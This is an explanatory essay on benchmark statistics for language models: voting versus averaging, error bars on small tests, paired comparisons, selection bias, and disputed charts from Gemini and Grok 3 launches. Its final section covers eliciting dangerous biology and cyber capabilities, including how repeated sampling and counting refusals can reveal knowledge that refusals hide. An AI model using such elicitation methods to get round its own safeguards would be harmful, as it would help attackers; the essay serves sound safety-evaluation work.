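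### Averaging steadies a score, but voting changes it

Averaging more replies gives a more precise estimate of the single-sample score, while taking a vote over more replies changes the expected score. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, with a 60% and a 61% chance of being right on each question. Averaging enough replies will reveal the one-point difference, but with large enough votes, both models will score 100%. Neither result is wrong, but an evaluator who wants a steadier single-sample score should average the replies instead of voting.

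Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model answers with one token and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, as a majority vote over very many samples would. This removes the noise from sampling but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In practice, some noise usually remains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each for several software agents, and their scores still varied at a temperature of zero. One Qwen3 agent's scores varied more at zero than at 0.6.

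### Thirty-question contests

Many evaluators test reasoning models on AIME, which has 30 questions a year. If a model gets one scored answer per question and 24 are right, its score is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} = 0.073$$

or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a score of 89% has a standard error of less than 0.3 points.

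In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the same questions, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random sampling. Single-sample scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30-question AIME 2024 and up to 13 on a 40-question contest. They call this variation a standard deviation, but independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so 15 is more likely a range. In their later tests, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

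They also found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Models tuned to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format, and worse without that format. One model's AIME score, averaged over several seeds, still differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. Sampling noise could account for about half of that gap, since the averages of five sets of ten runs would typically span around four points by chance.

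These effects are large enough to look like progress. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the DeepSeek model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three OpenRS models under standard conditions, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the DeepSeek model's 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept a clear advantage, at 37.0%. The researchers recommend running a small benchmark at least ten times and publishing the mean and standard deviation.

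Later measurements show how much averaging helps. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy averaged over eight replies per question for each of three seeds. A small Qwen model scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on one 30-question contest, but its average over four contests only ranged from 34.0% to 35.3%. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 replies per question and reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024. This roughly matches the formula, which divides a single-run standard deviation of 5 points by the square root of 32 to get 0.9. Averaging more replies does not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions.

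### Comparing two procedures on the same questions

When two procedures answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Both usually do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. If $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$ and $Q$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{Q}$.

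Suppose a vote among rationales and direct answering give these results on 198 questions:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 95 | 24 |
| Vote wrong | 10 | 69 |

The vote scores 60.1% and direct answering scores 53.0%, a difference of 7.1 points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, and chance could easily explain the result. The paired standard error is 2.9 points, so the difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero.

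Only the 34 questions on which the procedures differ help show which is better. Under the *sign test*, known in this setting as McNemar's test, a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 24 to 10 only 2.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The test requires a winner on each of these questions, so when scores are averages or give partial credit for tied votes, the evaluator should use the paired standard error.

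The same method works for the gain in score from using voting instead of a single sample, even when both scores come from the same saved replies. In the invented five-question benchmark, the average gain of 16 points has a standard error of 15, so five questions are far too few to show that voting helps.

Pairing works best when combined with averaging. Sida Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when one of them scores about 50%. The required gap falls to 8 points with either method alone and to between 2 and 4 points with both. Wang also found that the paired standard error, with one reply per question, is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. If a published comparison gives no results for individual questions, a reader can therefore treat a gap of less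 than two single-model standard errors as unproven.

An evaluator can also work out beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a paired test on 198 questions would detect 80% of the time, assuming evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. He gets 13.2 points with one reply per question and 7.5 with ten. He made a small arithmetic error, since the variance of the difference is 1/12 under his assumptions, not 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Most of the gains from voting in earlier sections were smaller than that.

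### Resampling the questions

For scores with no simple formula, such as the share of headroom gained, the evaluator can estimate the standard error with a *bootstrap*:

1. Draw Q questions at random from the benchmark with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the saved replies to each drawn question together.
3. Recompute the score, or the difference between two procedures.
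4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Resampling only the replies would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the example with 198 questions, it would give a vote over very many replies a standard error of almost zero instead of 3.6 points. Treating all 1,980 replies, ten per question, as independent is also wrong. It would give the average score a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.9. Averaging the vote over subsets of saved replies makes the score steadier but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

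When a benchmark contains groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or translations of one problem, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the groups and 0.44 when he didn't.

### Trying many prompts

A 5% threshold is meant for a single comparison. If an evaluator tests 20 prompts that are no better than the baseline, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 prompts would need a p-value below 0.25%. The count should include every prompt the evaluator tried, not only the published ones.

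This correction addresses false discoveries, but the winning prompt's score is also too high on average, because the prompt that scores best is likely to have been lucky on these questions. This effect is known as the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, report that the best of four equally good candidates scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above its true value, and the best of 16 scores 1.77 above.

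Suppose 16 prompts are equally good, and the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, as in the paired example. The noise specific to each prompt then has a standard error of 2.9/√2, or about 2.1 points. The highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average, compared with 2.1 points if there were only four prompts. Testing on more questions reduces this bias.

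Repeated tuning on a small set can make the bias much larger. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A McNemar test comparing the old and new instructions would not have fixed this, because its error rate applies to one candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions.

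The bias was smaller in a more ordinary search for prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned 11 models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. When they chose and scored the best candidate on the same questions, it scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. But the reference weights every shortlisted candidate almost equally, so part of that gap is the best candidate's real advantage. They also repeatedly chose a winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, which gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than using the same questions for both. This second gap is a better estimate of the bias.

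Picking the top model from a leaderboard has the same effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which two of 173 models shared first place at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks, found the winner of each draw, and measured how far its score in that draw exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller size of the draws, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The typical new record in 2025 beat the previous one by only 0.8 points.

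### A separate development set

The remedy is to choose the settings on a *development set*, a group of questions that don't count toward the final score. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the bias comes from using the same data to choose and to evaluate, so evaluators need a development set even when they don't train a model.

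The evaluator should use the development set, which can be the pilot questions from the previous section, to choose the prompt, worked examples, temperature, token limit, extraction rule and number of samples in the vote. The evaluator then runs the chosen procedure once on the test questions and publishes that score, even if another setting would have done better.

The number of samples is easy to overlook, because an evaluator can compute the vote for every smaller number from the saved replies and publish the best result. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question on half of the replies, then scored the other half. Accuracy was 2.2 points lower for Qwen and 2.6 points lower for Llama than when the same replies served for choosing and scoring.

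The development score can't replace the test score, even for a procedure that the evaluator hasn't tuned. Qwen's single-sample accuracy was 41.8% on the 47 questions that Bahuguna explored first, but 34.2% on the full set of 198.

If a benchmark is too small to set questions aside for tuning, the evaluator can split it in half, choose settings on each half and score them on the other. The average of the two scores uses every question, and neither choice of settings is scored on the questions used to make it. If the two halves lead to different settings, the average measures the whole process of tuning and testing instead of one fixed prompt.

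Readers can't usually tell how many settings an evaluator tried. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their plan before running the test and explain any later departures from it. For a majority-vote score, the plan should name the test questions, the full prompt and sampling settings, the number of votes, the tie and extraction rules, and the comparison the evaluator will treat as the main result.

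## Comparing scores obtained by different procedures

Error bars show how far chance could move a score, but they can't correct for a difference in procedure. If an evaluator scores one model by majority vote over several sampled answers and another on a single answer, adding questions narrows the error bars but doesn't make the comparison fair.

The choice of procedure can affect a score more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, gives three scores for it on the 2024 AIME: 74% with one reply per question, 83% with a vote among 64 replies, and 93% with the reply that a trained scoring function ranked highest out of 1,000. The announcement's opening claim that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on this contest is based on the 93% score.

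Suppose model A has a single-sample score $S_A$ and a majority-vote score $M_A$, and model B has only a single-sample score $S_B$. If a chart puts A's vote beside B's single reply, the visible gap is

$$M_A - S_B = (S_A - S_B) + (M_A - S_A)$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models' scores when each gives one reply per question, and the second is the amount voting added to A's score. A reader who sees only the total will attribute all of it to the model.

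### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with the claim that the largest, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), puts Ultra at 90.04%, human experts at 89.8% and the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, at 86.4%. GPT-4's figure came from a prompt with five worked examples and no vote. Ultra's came from the following rule:

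1. Sample 32 rationales and find the most common answer.
2. If agreement is above a threshold, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, ignore the rationales and return the model's greedy answer without a rationale.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, an answer with 24 of the 32 votes would be kept, while one with 12 votes would be replaced by the direct answer. Google tuned the threshold for each model on separate validation questions. It also applied the rule and two simpler procedures to GPT-4, so both models have scores under the same conditions.

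| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, no vote | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain vote among 32 rationales | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Vote among 32, with the fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led under three of the four procedures, although its 0.2-point lead when scored on a single greedy answer could be due to chance. Ultra led only under the procedure with the fallback rule.

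That rule can beat both of the procedures it combines. Let f be the share of questions on which the model falls back to its direct answer. If $D_f$ and $V_f$ are the accuracies of the direct answer and the vote on those questions alone, then

$$\text{score with the rule} = \text{score of the plain vote} + f\,(D_f - V_f)$$

The last term was 5 points for Ultra. If Ultra fell back on its direct answers for 20% of the questions, those answers must have been 25 points more accurate than its votes on the same questions. The term was about zero for GPT-4, so either the model almost never fell back or falling back lost about as many right answers as it gained.

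The rule itself is legitimate, since it works without an answer key and Google set the threshold on questions outside the test. It could also improve accuracy more than the agreement rule that Bahuguna tested, which always returned the most common answer. But Google presents it as the approach that gives Ultra its highest score, and a procedure chosen because it suits one model favors that model even when the rival is tested the same way. The figures support the claim that Ultra beat GPT-4 when both used this rule, but someone who planned to take a plain vote or read a single reply had no reason to prefer Ultra on this benchmark.

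The same row of Google's results contains a clearer false ranking. The smaller Gemini Pro scored 79.1% with the fallback rule and eight samples, just above the 78.4% that Google's older PaLM 2 scored with five worked examples and no vote. With five examples and no vote, Pro scored 71.8%, 6.6 points below PaLM 2.

Voting also enlarged Ultra's lead on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. *Gemini* reports a lead of more than 5 points over the previous best model, GPT-4V, but this compares a 32-sample vote by Ultra (62.4%) with a single reply by GPT-4V (56.8%). Ultra scored 59.4% with a single reply, so voting accounts for 3.0 points of the 5.6-point gap and the difference between the models for 2.6. Google also counts Ultra ahead in five of six disciplines. With one reply each, it led in four, because it scored 56.7% in business against GPT-4V's 59.3%.

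On GSM8K, the Gemini report compares Ultra's 94.4% with a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". But its table attributes the 92% to GPT-4 with further training and five worked examples, and doesn't mention majority voting. GPT-4 would have matched Ultra if voting had removed 30% of its errors.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI announced its Grok 3 models, a week after the release of that year's AIME questions. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the contest with "cons@64", a majority vote among 64 replies. The accompanying chart compared the Grok models with OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score did not use majority voting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collected the figures.

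| Model | One reply | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 86.6% | not shown |

The o3-mini score came from the benchmark *MathArena* (2025), which gives a model four attempts at each problem and publishes the share of attempts that succeed, so the score estimates single-sample accuracy. Grok 3's score with voting was 6.7 points higher. By the formula above, Grok 3 trailed by 9.3 points with one reply, and voting added 16 points. The contest had only 30 questions, too few to make even the 9.3-point gap conclusive.

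Grok 3's lead over o3-mini might have disappeared if o3-mini had also been scored with voting. Voting closed about 49% of the gap between Grok 3 mini's single-reply score and 100%. If it had done the same for o3-mini, that model would have scored about 93%, level with Grok 3. Voting also moved Grok 3 mini from about 5 points ahead of Grok 3 to 2.5 points behind.

Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote on X that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts.

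Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had drawn such charts. The o1 announcement used solid bars for single replies and shading for votes among 64 replies. But that chart compared only OpenAI's own models, and an appendix gave both AIME scores for all of them: 9.3% and 13.4% for GPT-4o, 44.6% and 56.7% for o1-preview, and 74.4% and 83.3% for o1. OpenAI (2025) used the shading again when it released o3-mini that January. As Data Phoenix points out, that chart was meant to show that a single reply from o3-mini beat even a vote by the older o1. The unequal comparison put OpenAI's new model at a disadvantage, whereas the one in xAI's chart favored xAI's new model.

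Power's claim covered every evaluation, not only AIME. On GPQA, *Grok 3 Scales Up* lists 85% and 84% for the two Grok models and 80% for o3-mini. The Grok models were set to use "a large but unspecified amount of computation", so these scores can't settle the argument.

xAI had published the single-reply scores too, so a careful reader could make the fair comparison. Many readers probably did not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had already called the meaning of the shading "a common missed detail" in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* he asked what the shaded regions in xAI's chart showed, and noted that nobody could tell what each score had cost to produce.

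Publishing both the single-reply score and the voting score for every model makes a comparison fair, but the two scores may rank the models differently. OpenAI tested o1 and o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. With one reply per question, o1 scored 77.3% and o1-preview 73.3%. With a vote among 64 replies, o1 scored 78.0% and o1-preview 78.3%, a difference of less than one question. Voting raised o1-preview's score by 5 points and o1's by less than 1. The single-reply score is more relevant to users who will read one reply, and the voting score to users who will pay for 64.

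### How evaluators report scores in 2026

The main independent evaluators publish averages of single replies rather than majority votes. The late 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the score on most tests as pass@1, averaged over any repeats. The company runs small tests more times than large ones, such as five times for a 40-question science test and once for a 1,000-question general test. Its prompts, which it publishes, contain instructions but no examples. The temperature is 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another. Ordinary models may write up to 16,384 tokens, and reasoning models as many as their developers allow.

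Two labels on that page are easy to misread. One test of data analysis uses "pass^5", which usually means the chance that all five attempts succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 33% on this measure but more than 99.9% on pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Another test uses a "3-judge majority", in which three models vote on whether a reply is correct. The model under test still gives only one reply per attempt.

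Epoch AI, a research organization, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on a set of AIME problems, and eight times on the hardest problems in MATH. It asks models to explain their reasoning without giving them examples, and uses the default temperature of each developer's service. Its charts show one standard error on either side of the mean, not a 95% interval, so bars that narrowly fail to overlap are not proof of a difference.

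Epoch AI's measurements also show that scores can depend heavily on unpublished settings. Anthropic had reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but could not find the exact cause because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI also uses a strict rule for extracting answers. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on these four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required form.

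Developers also increasingly average scores over repeated trials. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* labels all Gemini scores pass@1 unless otherwise specified, with default sampling settings and several trials on smaller benchmarks. Agentpedia, summarizing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an average of 95.0% over five trials on SWE-bench Verified. On a test of scientific work, the later Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor 24.7%. Vellum quotes standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for that test, so chance can't explain the improvement.

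Scores from voting still appear as a second figure beside the average score, and in some system cards' tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with one reply and 100% with a vote among eight replies. The model could run Python programs, and OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools.

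A table can mix procedures even when every entry is labeled pass@1, because developers rarely test their rivals' models themselves. Google DeepMind takes most rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements. xAI did something similar for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a footnote explained that each rival got the better of its self-reported and publicly available scores, and seven of the ten best results belonged to rivals. Using the best available score favors rivals, whereas the Grok 3 chart put them at a disadvantage, but it also lets the prompt, tools and token limit differ between columns.

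#### When the tested system is more than one model

Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions for safety reasons, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, at 64.9, with Opus answering the prompts it refused. Its standing fell significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Like Google's fallback rule, this arrangement is one that customers can use, but the score measures the two models together.

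Access to tools can affect a score just as much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score on *Humanity's Last Exam* of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. The card gives enough detail for readers to choose the right comparison, including the budget of up to 3 million tokens and the model that graded the answers.

#### Product modes that sample in parallel

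Some products generate several solutions to each question and combine them before showing the user an answer. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this "parallel thinking" in its description of Gemini's Deep Think mode. xAI sells a comparable mode, Grok 4 Heavy, which uses multiple agents. Scientific American reports that the regular Grok 4 with tools scored 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and Heavy scored 44.4%. The regular version cost $30 a month and Heavy cost $300.

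For such a product, pass@1 means one finished answer, and the developer usually doesn't disclose how many solutions were sampled to produce it. The label is accurate for the user, who asks once and reads one reply, but two pass@1 scores may no longer come from similar amounts of sampling. Comparing a Deep Think score with another model's score from single rationales repeats the problem of the Grok 3 chart, except that readers can't look up a Deep Think score obtained without parallel sampling.

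Outside evaluators have trouble filling the gap. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the researchers had to enter problems in the Gemini app by hand because Google offered no programming interface for Deep Think. In the app, the model could also search the web and run code. The model they tested was a "variation" of the one that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so that result may not apply to it.

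The fairest comparison in these cases is between products, with the price or total tokens listed beside each score. A score based on single replies from an ordinary reasoning model also needs this information, because the length of each reply depends on the reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its index on each model, based on token counts reported by providers where possible.

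### What a published score should state

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the measurement from the description alone. For a score that uses rationales or votes, the description needs:

- the exact model version and product mode, any tools, and what happens when the model refuses
- the benchmark version and the number of questions
- the full prompt, including worked examples and the required answer format
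- the temperature, top-p and top-k
- the number of replies per question, and whether the score is their average, a vote or something else
- the extraction rule, the rule for matching equivalent answers, and the share of replies with no readable answer
- the tie rule
- the token limit, the share of replies that reached it, and the average length of a reply
- the baseline for any claimed gain, run on the same questions with the same settings
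- the standard error, and whether it covers the choice of questions or only repeated runs
- the origin of every rival's score, with a warning wherever its procedure differs

Most of this information fits in a paragraph, and the prompt and code can go in an appendix. If there is room to add only one thing to the percentage, it should be the number of replies and how the evaluator combined them. Publishing the saved replies is even better, because other people can then apply their own rules for extracting answers and breaking ties.

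### Reading an incomplete claim

In the Grok 3 announcement, xAI also writes that Grok 3 mini reached 95.8% on AIME 2024. The sentence does not give the number of replies, the prompt or any other setting, but a reader can work out part of what the score means.

A score of 95.8% on 30 questions is about 28.7 right answers. Grading one answer per question would give a whole number, so xAI must have averaged over several replies or votes, or given partial credit for ties.

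It is also unclear whether Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024 is an average or a vote. The same paragraph labels the 93.3% on AIME 2025 as a vote among 64 samples but gives the 95.8% no label. If the 95.8% is a vote, the model's single-sample score is lower. On AIME 2025, voting cut Grok 3 mini's error rate by 49% and Grok 3's by 70%. Cuts of that size would put Grok 3 mini's single-sample score on AIME 2024 at about 92% or 86%. These are rough guesses, but they show that a rival with a single-sample score of 90% might be better or worse than Grok 3 mini.

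The unreported token limit and extraction rule matter less here because the model scored 95.8%, so truncated or misread replies can have lowered the score by at most 4.2 points. The same omissions would be serious for a score of 50%, which such replies could have lowered by much more.

The model may also have seen the questions before it was tested. The AIME 2024 questions had been public for about a year, but the AIME 2025 questions had been out for only a week. *MathArena* adds a warning to results from models released after the contest. xAI gives no baseline in the sentence, so readers can't tell from the figure how much of the accuracy came from reasoning and how much from voting.

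The claim therefore supports only the conclusion that Grok 3 mini answered nearly all the questions in a year-old contest correctly, using some procedure that drew more than one reply per question. A reader would need the single-sample scores of both models under the same settings before using the claim as evidence that one reply is right 96% of the time, or that the model beats a particular rival.

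## Using the method in tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes also use benchmarks to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A malicious user can also prompt the model to reason step by step, sample several responses and take the most common answer. Safety evaluators are therefore more interested in a score near the top of what the model can do than in its single-sample score.

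### Why too little elicitation is the costlier error

Some developers decide in advance how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Suppose a developer's warning level is 80% on some test, and a model scores 77% with one reply per question and 82% when the most common answer among several replies is used. An evaluator who samples only one reply per question will place the model below the warning level, but users can still sample several and use the most common answer.

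If the measured score is too low, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out that people could train a model further if its developer publishes it or someone steals it, and by then it is too late to add safeguards. A score that is too high can also cause problems, such as a delayed release or a model that refuses legitimate questions from biologists, but the developer can remove needless safeguards after more testing.

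Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of overlooking it and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of needless safeguards. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{false}}}$$

If overlooking the ability would be nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 10%. To justify leaving them out, the developer needs strong evidence that the ability is absent, and a low score from a careless prompt is weak evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), better elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

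### Consensus scoring in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In its August 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported a score of "69% consensus@10", meaning a majority vote among ten replies, on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI made the test with the company Gryphon Scientific and has not published the questions. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI says the test has 60 questions with four options each.

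OpenAI was using larger votes by April 2025, when it published the o3 system card. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared developers' safety reports in July 2025, lists o3's multiple-choice biology scores as votes among 32 replies. Increasing the vote from 10 replies to 32 probably had little effect on accuracy, since GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points on MMLU when the vote grew from 5 replies to 20.

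Voting suits multiple-choice questions better than the any-correct score, because random guessing with 32 tries would earn an almost perfect any-correct score.

In 2026, refusals affected the scores on this test more than a vote is likely to. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a user might still extract. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores, 63.33% if refusals count as errors and 90.00% if they count as successes. On 60 questions, that means 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, or 48 right answers, so Astra would reach it by answering at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Leaving out refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%.

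OpenAI noted in the card for the earlier GPT-5.4 that it also crossed the 80% threshold only when refusals counted as successes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a best score of 84.1%, again counting refusals as successes. OpenAI's descriptions of the test in these three cards don't give the number of model replies or mention a vote among them. A score of 84.1% is about 50.5 questions out of 60, so it is probably an average over several attempts.

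The way an evaluator counts refusals can also change the result of a vote. If a model refuses a question 90% of the time, 32 samples have a 97% chance of including at least one answer. An evaluator who leaves refusals out of the vote will count that answer, while one who treats "refused" as an answer will record a refusal. Leaving refusals out is closer to what a persistent user could do by asking again.

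OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes biology tests of gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that spends more compute on each question by working on it in parallel. OpenAI ran these tests because parallel compute can raise some scores and the ordinary gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. It then treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

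### How other developers sample

The Future of Life Institute's table shows how differently seven developers reported their use of repeated sampling in mid-2025.

| Developer | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vote among 32 replies on multiple-choice questions | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| Anthropic | At least one success in 5 attempts on a long virology task | At least one success in 30 attempts |
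| Google DeepMind, Meta | No repeated sampling mentioned | No repeated sampling mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

The any-correct score suits the cybersecurity tests because the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so an attacker would know when an attempt had worked. But the score depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model solves a challenge 5% of the time, it has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. The OpenAI and Anthropic scores are therefore not comparable, even on challenges of equal difficulty.

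A single attempt can represent some threats better than many attempts. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the single-sample score for a test of breaking into web applications, partly because defenders may notice an attacker who makes many attempts. An attacker who has only one chance before being noticed needs a model that succeeds reliably.

Developers also leave out details that would let readers judge the elicitation. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* None of the reports described the elicitation in full. The researchers suggest that developers may fear helping attackers or losing commercial secrets. They recommend that developers with these concerns give the full details to an independent third party, which can then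 state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice.

### Which people to compare with

A voted score of 70% is hard to interpret without human scores on the same questions. In the December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared its models with two human scores on the tacit-knowledge test: 57% for the median expert and 80% for a "consensus" of experts. All the models beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus. In the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) kept the consensus score but replaced the median expert with the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. Every model shown except o3-mini beat this expert, but again none beat the consensus.

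The consensus score uses the most common expert answer to each question, so it is a majority vote among people. An invented example shows why it can be so much higher than the individual scores.

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
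| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Each expert scores 60%, but their majority vote scores 80% because they have different gaps in their knowledge. A model that knew exactly what expert A knows, and answered consistently, would score 60% whether it gave one reply or took a vote among 32 replies.

Evaluators calculate a voted model score in the same way as an expert consensus score, but an individual expert is often the better comparison. One person asked the same question 32 times would mostly repeat the same answer, so voting would change that person's score very little. If the concern is that a model could replace an expert adviser, evaluators should compare the voted score with a single expert's score. Comparing it with the consensus tests whether the model could replace a whole panel, which is a much higher standard than a novice's adviser needs to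 meet. The single-sample score is the closest counterpart to the average score of individual experts.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the consensus score as the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test and the 80th-percentile expert's score on the other three tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra scored 63.33% even with every refusal counted as an error, so it would have been just above the threshold if OpenAI had used that expert's score there too.

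OpenAI has also changed its label for the 54% threshold on ProtocolQA, a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures. Its cards for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 call this the consensus score, while those for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra call it the 80th-percentile score. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes, which is below the threshold under either label. But readers can't tell whether the model fell short of one strong expert or of a group.

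The people and the model should also take the same test under similar conditions. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had compared the model only with older Gemini models. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But the researchers point out that on one test, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions than the model had. For its virology test, the nonprofit SecureBio gave each expert questions suited to that person's field, while a model has to answer questions from every field.

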